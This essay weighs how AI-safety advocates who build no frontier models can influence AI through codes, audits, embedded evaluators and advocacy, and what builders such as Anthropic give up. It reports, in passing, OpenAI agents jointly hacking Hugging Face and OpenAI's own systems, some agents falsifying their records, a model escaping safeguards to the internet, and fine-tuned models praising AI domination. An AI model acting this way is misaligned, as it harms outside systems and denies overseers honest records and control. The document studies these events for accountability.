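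In *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl blamed industry pressure. They found that large developers were invited to special workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had far fewer chances to influence them. This is good evidence of unequal access, but it does not prove why the chairs made a particular change. The chairs also had legal reasons to narrow the list, since the Act ties these duties to the abilities of the most advanced models, and even far less capable systems can discriminate.

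Meta still refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, perhaps partly because the drafters had made it easier to accept. Drafters who want a voluntary code to bind the most important companies have to write terms those companies will accept.

### METR and Josh Engels

METR tests how well AI models can act on their own and whether they might cause a catastrophe. It does not take payment from companies for these assessments, but it needs their permission to see unreleased models. Redwood Research, another non-profit, works on similar terms. Its *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* praises METR's earlier review of Anthropic's evidence about sabotage by its models, and invites other companies to get in touch if they want something similar.

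Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team for METR in August 2026 and announced the move in September, days after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. According to The Indian Express (2026), he had enjoyed his work at Google and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He thought there was a "terrifying chance" that AI would cause immense harm within five years, and wanted developers to slow down until researchers could align their models. At METR he plans to study how training produces misaligned behaviour, whether current protections are good enough and whether the field is on track to solve alignment.

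Engels gave up an employee's everyday access to one company's unreleased models to join METR, which examines several companies and publishes its findings. He brought recent experience of how a frontier developer does safety work, which an evaluator needs to ask for the right records. Google can hire another safety researcher, so his departure probably harmed it little. His influence will depend mainly on how much companies let METR see.

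### The review of the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate after its agents jointly attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI. They had agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered the agents' actions and reasoning, but not how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned remedies were adequate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had also limited the period under review. That period excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

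OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts of the agents' work, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much larger set. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators picked 100 random messages that agents had sent each other and looked in it for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. METR concluded that it had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the agents' main message board.

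The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a thorough investigation requires, which is more than OpenAI provided.

| What METR says investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, but not of the main one |
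| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, some with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for signs of similar incidents | None, because training was out of scope |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model and barred its own researchers from using it. That was a reasonable excuse for withholding the model, but without access to it, the investigators could not check whether it would behave the same way again.

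They also depended on OpenAI for their tools. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them, with about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Some of the attacking agents had run on the same model. METR warned that the model sometimes described deceptive behaviour too charitably, and METR could not rule out deliberate deception in the model's analysis. Some agents had also experimented with falsifying their own records. METR estimated that about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications, although it found no sign that agents had used them to hide anything important.

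OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. The private version contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, which paraphrased some of the others. METR had secured the right to describe the general terms of its access, and it could also say whether important information was missing. It stated that, apart from redactions noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

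OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes. METR stood by its findings, but admitted in a footnote that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators again, and that this had affected some of its drafting decisions. The admission is to METR's credit, but it shows that a company can influence an evaluator without censoring anything, because the evaluator hopes to be invited back.

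The public still learned a great deal. METR's 91-page analysis came out on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, which drew partly on the outside investigation. OpenAI called that investigation independent when it announced its findings. In Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and said she was speaking only for herself. The review very probably made the public account more complete, but there is no evidence that it changed OpenAI's safeguards, which the investigators had no authority to examine.

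A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of the report criticised OpenAI's terms and wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes in the United States. The NTSB makes no aircraft and relies on manufacturers' engineers to help establish the facts. But it has the legal power to demand evidence, and it decides for itself what caused a crash and what to publish.

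### Laws that give auditors access

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits of the most powerful AI models. Bengio supported the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. But as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out, neither New York nor California requires independent audits.

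Illinois became the first state to do so in July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. From January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the results.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the unredacted versions of whatever the company publishes. The company may require auditors to read these on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Auditors must also have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier AI safety, which could create jobs for researchers who have left the companies.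 Researchers who still own shares in a former employer would have a conflict of interest, which the auditor's report must disclose.

This gives outsiders a right that METR did not have at OpenAI, but for a narrower purpose. The auditor checks whether a company has followed the law and its own safety framework. A company with a weak framework can pass the audit and still be dangerous. The auditor also can't stop a release.

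The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. It may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but must explain why as far as it safely can. DLA Piper notes that state officials have no explicit right to see the full report. The auditor may therefore know of a serious problem that neither the public nor the government can read about.

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer counts as large only if its annual revenue is more than $500 million, so even the $3 million fine is less than 0.6% of its revenue. A fine under the EU's AI Act, at 3% of turnover, grows with the company. The revenue threshold also exempts any developer that trains a very powerful model but has little revenue, which could include a start-up trying to build superintelligence without selling other products first.

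California took a different approach in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with rules on their independence and integrity. A CalMatters summary written before AB 1405's final amendments says the state could investigate auditors and remove those who broke the rules from the registry. Assessments remain voluntary for companies, so the laws do not guarantee auditors any work. MLex (2026) describes the laws as a first step towards audit requirements.

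SB 813 may help non-builders more at the drafting stage. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill as it stood in July, describes a seven-member commission that would write standards for auditors. Two members would come from businesses that develop or deploy AI. The others would include an academic expert on AI safety and representatives of workers and civil society. Independent experts could also propose standards to the commission. But a company would not become liable just for failing to meet the commission's standards, so another law, a buyer or an insurer would have to give companies a reason to meet them.

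### Embedded evaluators

Annual auditors can miss a great deal between visits. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outside examiners who check an AI company's safety practice with the same access as employees. Anthropic promised to admit some. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same and that Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella supported independent safety evaluators.

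An embedded evaluator could see how a company decides what to test and when to release a model. METR's investigators were not allowed to assess this at OpenAI. But a company that grants access voluntarily can also refuse it. White notes that Anthropic had recently decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute for testing.

On 30 November Amodei asked Congress to make embedded evaluators compulsory, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He also wanted the government to be able to halt the development of any model too powerful to contain easily. The two measures would work better together, since an evaluator who found such a model could report it to a government able to halt its development.

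The terms these evaluators work under will determine how independent they are. Anthropic had already suggested some in June, which the California committee quotes. Evaluators would see the company's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models and publish their own review. They could criticise the company freely, including how it had treated them, as long as they did not reveal confidential information. Those terms would have removed much of OpenAI's control over METR's report.

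Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may also come to share their assumptions, which 80,000 Hours warned can happen to employees. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faces a similar problem with the inspectors it stations at nuclear power plants, so it limits how long each can stay at one site. The inspectors work for the commission, so a plant can't get rid of one by cancelling a contract.

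### Standards proposed by builders

Frontier developers know things that outsiders don't, and they have proposed many rules of their own. In June 2026 OpenAI published a plan for federal regulation in which a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would have to evaluate powerful models before their release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined the plan clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She found that CAISI could not block a release and that a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so a shortage of government staff could let a model be released before its evaluation was finished.

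Khan also found that CAISI would develop its methods jointly with the companies it was measuring. There is no agreed way yet to measure loss of control or how far AI is improving itself, so CAISI would need the companies' help. The plan would also override state laws, and if Congress overrode them before CAISI was ready, companies might for a time face no working rules.

Eight days later, Anthropic published a stricter plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which says that governments should be able to block dangerous deployments and fine repeat offenders a rising share of their worldwide revenue. It would also cover developers that spend more than $1 billion on AI research, even if they earn little. Builders can therefore support rules that would restrict them. They may also expect these rules to be harder on smaller competitors, and Khan warns that the cost of audits and evaluations in OpenAI's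 plan could act as a toll on start-ups trying to reach the frontier.

In interviews in 2025, Demis Hassabis suggested an international body to watch for unsafe AI projects, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. It would work alongside a shared research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory. The IAEA's inspectors do not build weapons, so people who refused to build frontier AI could do the equivalent job. But governments would have to create such a body, and no standards body can force a company to admit inspectors unless a state backs it.

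In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that the limits would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. If it gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n pieces that actually came next, then:

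perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose the probabilities for three pieces were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely pieces. Better models have lower perplexity, so Pachocki's limit would be a minimum perplexity.

Companies already measure perplexity during training, so they could tell when they were approaching a limit. Outsiders would have more trouble checking. A company that wanted to continue training would have a reason to make its model look worse than it was, so an evaluator would need the original trained model and a trustworthy set of test texts. Different models also divide text into pieces of different sizes, which makes their raw scores hard to compare. Later training can make a model much better at mathematics or hacking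 without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Pachocki also proposed using other measurements.

He did not say what the first limit should be or when it should begin. Altman endorsed the idea, but a company gives up nothing by supporting a limit that has no number. If the companies chose the number themselves, they could set it beyond anything they planned to build soon, and they might break antitrust law by agreeing to it. Outsiders could help by proposing the number and deciding whether anyone had reached the milestone, if the companies let them.

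### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is an example of rules written entirely without the makers. All nine countries with nuclear weapons stayed away from the negotiations, and 122 countries voted to adopt the treaty at the United Nations in July 2017. It bans its members from making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, or helping anyone else to do so. The treaty came into force in January 2021, and more than 70 countries have joined, none of which has nuclear weapons.

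The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has had little visible effect on arsenals. On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China had about 270 warheads in 2017 and about 600 in 2025. Russia placed nuclear weapons in Belarus in 2023. Since the vote, Finland and Sweden have joined NATO, an alliance that relies on nuclear deterrence. The world total has fallen since 2017, but only because Russia and the United States have been dismantling warheads they had already retired.

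Supporters reply that the treaty was meant first to make nuclear weapons less respectable, which takes time. They point out that the countries that make the weapons took it seriously enough to oppose it. In 2016 the United States warned its NATO allies that a ban could interfere with their military cooperation, and in 2020 it urged countries that had joined to withdraw. A government has little reason to oppose a treaty it expects to have no effect, though the United States may simply have been cautious.

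Some investors changed their policies too. In January 2018, six months after the vote, ABP, the pension fund for Dutch public employees, decided to sell its shares in companies involved in nuclear weapons. Campaigners credit the treaty. But Norway's government fund had begun excluding such companies more than a decade earlier, so investors were already moving in that direction. The companies also still had governments as customers.

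The best case that the treaty has influenced the nuclear powers concerns nuclear threats. In June 2022, after Russia had hinted at using nuclear weapons in Ukraine, the treaty's members condemned all nuclear threats, "explicit or implicit". That November, the leaders of the G20, which includes several nuclear powers, declared that threatening to use nuclear weapons was inadmissible. Supporters think the treaty's members helped to establish this language. But the G20 countries had strong reasons of their own to make the declaration, and Russia continued to make threats.

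The drafters also had to leave gaps that they could fill only with the makers' help. The treaty lets a nuclear power join and then destroy its weapons under the supervision of an international authority, but does not name the authority or specify how it would check. Inspectors would have to confirm that a warhead was real without learning how to build one, and the countries that know most about warheads had refused to take part.

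The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has the opposite bias. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of it, and it allowed five countries to keep their nuclear weapons while inspectors checked that others were not making any. Almost every country has joined, the inspection system works, and the treaty probably helped to keep the number of nuclear powers low. The nuclear-armed countries supplied the power to enforce it and used that power mainly on other countries.

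The countries that wrote the 2017 ban had nothing that the nuclear powers needed and could not get elsewhere. The European Union has more leverage over AI companies, because they want to sell to its 450 million people. Meta could refuse to sign the code that Bengio helped write, but it still has to obey the AI Act if it wants to offer its models in Europe.

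## What abstainers lose and what builders give up

Most people who refuse to build frontier AI have nothing like the bargaining power that the European Union gets from its market. Some technologists who fear AI have therefore concluded that they must build it to influence how it develops.

### Anthropic's calculated bet

Anthropic has called its decision to build a technology it considers dangerous "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. In an early statement of its views, Anthropic admitted that it was not confident AI would turn out well.

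Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, restated the case in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He thinks the danger of building AI depends on how carefully developers train, test and guard their models, and he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy Anthropic's safety practices to attract staff and customers. When people join Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do.

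The bet succeeds only if four claims are true: powerful AI is coming whatever Anthropic does; a company at the frontier has influence it would otherwise lack; that influence does more good than the company does harm by speeding up the race; and the need to make money doesn't change the company so much that the benefit disappears.

Other companies would certainly continue without Anthropic. Several are only months behind, and judging by the race models, one firm's exit from a crowded field changes the others' incentives only slightly. But Amodei wants Congress to limit how quickly companies use new models to build their successors. If a law could do that, the arrival date of more powerful AI is partly a political choice.

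Amodei (2026) also argues, in the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or places it in the hands of authoritarian powers. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI is coming regardless. If OpenAI and Google would carry on without Anthropic, its absence would neither hand AI to China nor deprive people of most of its benefits. The argument works better against a different proposal, a halt by every company in the democracies.

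The evidence that frontier companies have influence is stronger. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credits Anthropic's safety policy with prompting the rival policies and state laws that followed it. In 2026 METR spent nearly three months inside Anthropic. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, reports that METR found the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. An outside group could not have learned this without a builder's cooperation, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

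It is much harder to judge whether this influence outweighs the harm. Amodei accepts that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but also accelerates the field. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, a persistent critic of the AI companies, replies that Anthropic encourages its rivals both to copy its precautions and to race towards superintelligence. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he says he thinks this is a poor exchange because even Anthropic's precautions are woefully inadequate. He adds that a company could set the same example from second place, as Amodei partly concedes.

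A simple calculation shows what they disagree about. Suppose Anthropic's example reduces the chance of disaster by a fraction a, while the extra competition raises it by a fraction b. The original chance is then multiplied by:

(1 − a) × (1 + b)

If the company's example cuts the danger by a fraction a and the competition it adds raises the danger by a fraction b, the company does good overall only if b is less than a / (1 − a). For example, if its example cuts the danger by 10%, it does harm overall once competition adds more than about 11%. Nobody has measured either number. Amodei says Anthropic's record validates his strategy, but the practices that rivals have copied are evidence only about a.

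### What abstainers have to do without

A group that trains no frontier models can't examine one before its release, or repeat part of the training to find out where a behaviour came from. It also lacks the money to try. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's filing for its stock-market listing, puts Anthropic's cash on hand at $131 billion, and safety charities would struggle to raise a thousandth of that.

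Open-weight models make up for some of this. Researchers can watch such a model's internal activity, alter it and retrain the model, which customers of a closed model mostly can't do. Independent researchers have made important discoveries this way. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure computer code without warning the user. Some of the models then gave harmful advice and praised AI domination in conversations unrelated to code. The effect was clearest in OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the team retrained through a paid service, but it also appeared in an open-weight model from Alibaba, whose internal workings other people could study.

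| Research question | What outsiders can do with open-weight models | What still needs a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| How does a model represent a plan or a falsehood? | Read and change its internal activity | Checking the findings on the newest models |
| Can a little bad training spoil a model's general behaviour? | Repeat the training and vary it | Finding out whether this has happened to a commercial model |
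| Will a safeguard work on a more capable model? | Test it on models that are some months behind | Testing it before the new model is released |
| Why did a particular closed model misbehave? | Look for similar behaviour elsewhere | The model itself and its training records |

How much abstainers lose depends largely on whether dangerous behaviour develops gradually. If it does, a safeguard that works on today's open-weight models will probably need only modest changes for the next frontier model. If new dangers appear suddenly at the frontier, researchers without access may spend their time on problems that no longer matter most. Faster progress increases the loss. If models improve twice as fast, a model six months behind the frontier is as far behind in ability as one a year behind used to be.

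Researchers who abstain can still pay to use released models and sometimes negotiate further access, as METR and Redwood Research have, but only on the companies' terms. METR could not have answered its questions about OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face by studying open-weight models, because the main model involved was not publicly available.

### Invitations from governments

In September 2026 builders seemed to get the most important invitations. The Associated Press reported that Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. Six days later President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, though nobody can enforce them in court. Amodei notes that the accord advocated steps similar to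 the embedded evaluators he had proposed.

Governments that want promises about AI companies' behaviour have to ask the companies, which gives builders some say over what they promise. An organisation that builds nothing dangerous could not usefully sign such a promise, because it has no models to control.

Policymakers don't need builders to explain the danger. Geoffrey Hinton has briefed members of Congress since leaving Google. In July 2023, a Senate subcommittee heard Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two professors who run no AI company. Bengio and Yejin Choi of Stanford University also briefed the UN Security Council in September 2025. Prominent academics have had the same kind of hearing as chief executives in both Congress and the Security Council.

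Few abstainers can expect Hinton's access to governments. He has a Nobel Prize and spent decades developing the methods behind today's AI, so his reputation comes partly from building. An unknown researcher probably won't get a meeting with a senator whether they stay at Anthropic or resign, so an ordinary employee gives up little access to governments by leaving.

An invitation also doesn't mean anyone will follow the speaker's advice. Two days after Amodei spoke at the Security Council, a court in Washington upheld his own government's decision to label Anthropic a danger to its military supply chain.

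### The pause commitment Anthropic dropped

Builders can delay a model directly, whereas abstainers have to persuade someone else to do it. Anthropic's original 2023 promise, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

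Anthropic (2026) dropped this promise from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0, released on 24 February. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's main reason was a collective action problem, because the danger depends on what every frontier developer does and one that slowed down alone would fall behind. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who thought it made no sense to make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that the company also blamed heightened competition and the lack of effective regulation.

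This is direct evidence that competition changed what Anthropic was willing to promise. The company could reply that the change follows from its bet, because a careful developer that falls behind has less influence. But that reasoning would justify almost any concession that kept Anthropic at the frontier. The old commitment was useful because Anthropic set the conditions for pausing while it had no valuable model waiting.

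People disagree about how much Anthropic had promised. In the LessWrong forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader thought it would be odd if a promise to delay applied only when others delayed too. But an earlier article they were discussing had predicted that such policies would work mainly through government action, and had allowed for escape clauses. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic now relies on arguments that it finds reasonable itself.

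Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders cannot check what the company believes, and it has an enormous financial interest in believing that safe AI is possible.

### Investors and computing contracts

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market listing in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) gives the company's revenue for the first half of the year as $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier.

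The new shareholders have little formal power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake can appoint most of the board. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters that go to shareholders. The company is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' profits against its public purpose and the interests of people it affects. These limits should reassure anyone who fears that investors will force Anthropic to take more risks, though the *Los Angeles Times* columnist complains that ordinary shareholders will have no voice.

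Anthropic's contracts limit it more than its shareholders do. Mowshowitz estimates from the filing that the company has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, so the commitment equals about 12 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic has to keep growing quickly, which probably means selling better models, so even founders who put safety first would find it hard to stop training for a year.

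Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, and that rivals will win if Anthropic fails to achieve it. The company is therefore counting on a process that Amodei wants Congress to slow down. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that safety might not keep up.

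### The six-week delay

On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

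Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept doing smaller-scale research and development during the delay. Amodei conceded that this would recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News. But Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. If they stay there, this could slow the development of its models for much longer than six weeks.

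Amodei also announced that Anthropic, as an experiment, will wait 14 days after training a model that sets a new standard of ability before using it to help develop more powerful successors. Staff may still use the model for safety and security research if they judge it safe enough. The Business Times reported that he wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. If a company finished such a model every three months, a 14-day wait would keep each model out of development work for about 15% of the time before the next one arrived. A 60-day wait would take up about two thirds of that time, and a 90-day wait nearly all of it.

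Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or can check that the company keeps to the 14 days. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing, so the announcement was not entirely new. It had also released new models on 22 September and 9 November, so it kept selling better products while it urged everyone to slow down.

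The earlier disclosure makes the delay more believable, because a false statement to investors could bring legal penalties. It also means that Anthropic decided to wait while it was trying to sell shares. In late October Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the company would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. The delay suggests he was at least partly wrong.

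OpenAI had paused training and evaluating most of its strongest models in September, after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet. Business Standard reports that OpenAI said the pause damaged its competitive position. Builders can therefore stop for weeks without an agreement, even under heavy commercial pressure. Neither company has given up a whole generation of models, which would be a much harder test. A six-week delay at Anthropic does little to slow the field if OpenAI or Google releases an equivalent model in the meantime.

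### Asking for rules as an interested party

Companies that ask for regulation have to persuade people that they aren't trying to protect themselves from competition. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear in pursuit of regulatory capture, in which a company uses the rules to its own advantage.

Critics had more reason for suspicion after a leak in October 2026 revealed that Anthropic had been privately showing congressional staff a draft bill. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model and, according to Tech Trenches, only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state rules. In the essay he published six weeks later, Amodei asked for broader powers to halt dangerous models and said that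 states should be free to go further in most areas. Anthropic may have changed its mind after the criticism, since it had promised to revise the part about state laws. But outsiders could reasonably wonder which version it would press for in private.

UA.News also cites a defence from the economist Alex Tabarrok, who thinks real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly out of sight, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public. Amodei's essays are part of that public argument, but the public saw the draft bill only because someone leaked it.

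Hinton could ask for the same law without anyone suspecting him of protecting a company's sales, but he would have to rely on other people's evidence about unreleased models. A builder has better evidence but more doubtful motives, so legislators should use that evidence but have someone else check it.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

A supplier can also build a technology but forbid certain uses. Anthropic tried this with its model Claude, which the US military was already using in classified systems. In talks that collapsed in the winter of 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States.

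Besides taking its business elsewhere, the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March under two different laws, which let it stop its contractors from using Claude too. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the government normally reserves this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, though no court has confirmed the figure.

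Other companies were ready to replace Anthropic. Within hours of the government's break with Anthropic in late February, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, and xAI had also agreed to do so. OpenAI accepted that the military could use its models for all lawful purposes, but Altman said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Anthropic's public refusal may have made it harder for OpenAI to accept a contract without such language. It is hard to know how much the language restricts the Pentagon.

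The military found Claude hard to give up. It used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had failed. By November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the military was no longer using Claude for "war activities". He also complained that Anthropic's restrictions ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which was a broader description than the company's own.

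In August a federal judge in California struck down one of Anthropic's two designations because the government had punished the company for speaking publicly about its concerns. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges thought Anthropic could influence how the model behaved because it had trained the model and could in theory update it. They also cited occasions when Claude had reportedly refused the government's requests. A developer needs this influence to make a model safe, but the court treated it as a reason for the military to distrust the supplier.

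In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A think tank aligned with Trump then filed opposing arguments that cited the company's own warnings about frontier AI, Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*. On 18 November the government also urged the court to refuse. The appeals court's ruling still stood when Anthropic's shares began trading the next day.

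Anthropic kept its models out of some military uses and showed that a company can survive such a refusal, but it does not seem to have stopped the military from getting similar AI elsewhere. Google had a much easier time leaving Project Maven in 2018, partly because it could let its contract expire and did not have to insist on limits with a customer that still wanted its product. If Anthropic had never built Claude, it would not have been punished, but it would have had no contract in which to insist on limits.

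### The argument for shutting down

Some critics think a safety-minded frontier company should shut down. They imagine OpenAI or Anthropic announcing that powerful AI could kill everyone, that nobody knows how to make it safe, and that the company refuses to be responsible for building it. They don't expect this alone to end the race. But companies constantly say they would slow down if their rivals did, and one that actually stopped would show the others, and governments, that it was serious.

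The announcement would be an extremely costly signal, because Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and investors value it at more than $1 trillion. If a struggling start-up closed, people might dismiss its stated reasons as an excuse for running out of money, but Anthropic would be giving up too much for a publicity stunt.

Defenders of building reply that the company would no longer be able to study its most capable models as it trained them. Supporters of closure answer that it could spend its remaining money on safety research instead, using open-weight models or access negotiated with other developers. If 2,000 researchers each cost $5 million a year, the $131 billion that Anthropic had before its listing could pay for 13 years of research. But suppliers would claim much of that money under their computing contracts, and shareholders would probably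 sue. The law does not seem to forbid closure, since a public benefit corporation doesn't have to put profit above everything else. The founders still hold a majority in most shareholder votes, though they would need the board to agree.

Rivals would also benefit, since they could take over Anthropic's customers and many of its researchers and chips. Researchers who moved to OpenAI or Google might have less influence over safety there. Closing Anthropic would therefore work much better if much of its staff also left frontier development.

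Anthropic could stop training more capable models but keep selling its existing ones, which would preserve some revenue and staff for safety research. Its customers would gradually leave as competitors released better models, so it might have only a year or two to persuade governments to act. If governments did nothing, it could start training again. But rivals and governments would know this, so the halt would be less convincing than closing the company.

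The most serious objection to Anthropic closing to warn governments is that it can do so only once. If governments ignored the warning, Anthropic could no longer delay a model, admit outside evaluators or refuse a military contract, and the remaining developers might be less careful. Waiting preserves these options, and the warning might have more effect later, when the danger is easier to see. But a company could use the same argument to put off closing every year until it is too late.

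Supporters of closure therefore ask builders what would make them stop, and how anyone else would know. A builder could answer by publishing specific conditions in advance and letting an independent body decide whether they had been met. Until February 2026, Anthropic's promise to pause training was at least a partial answer, although the company itself would have decided when the promise applied.
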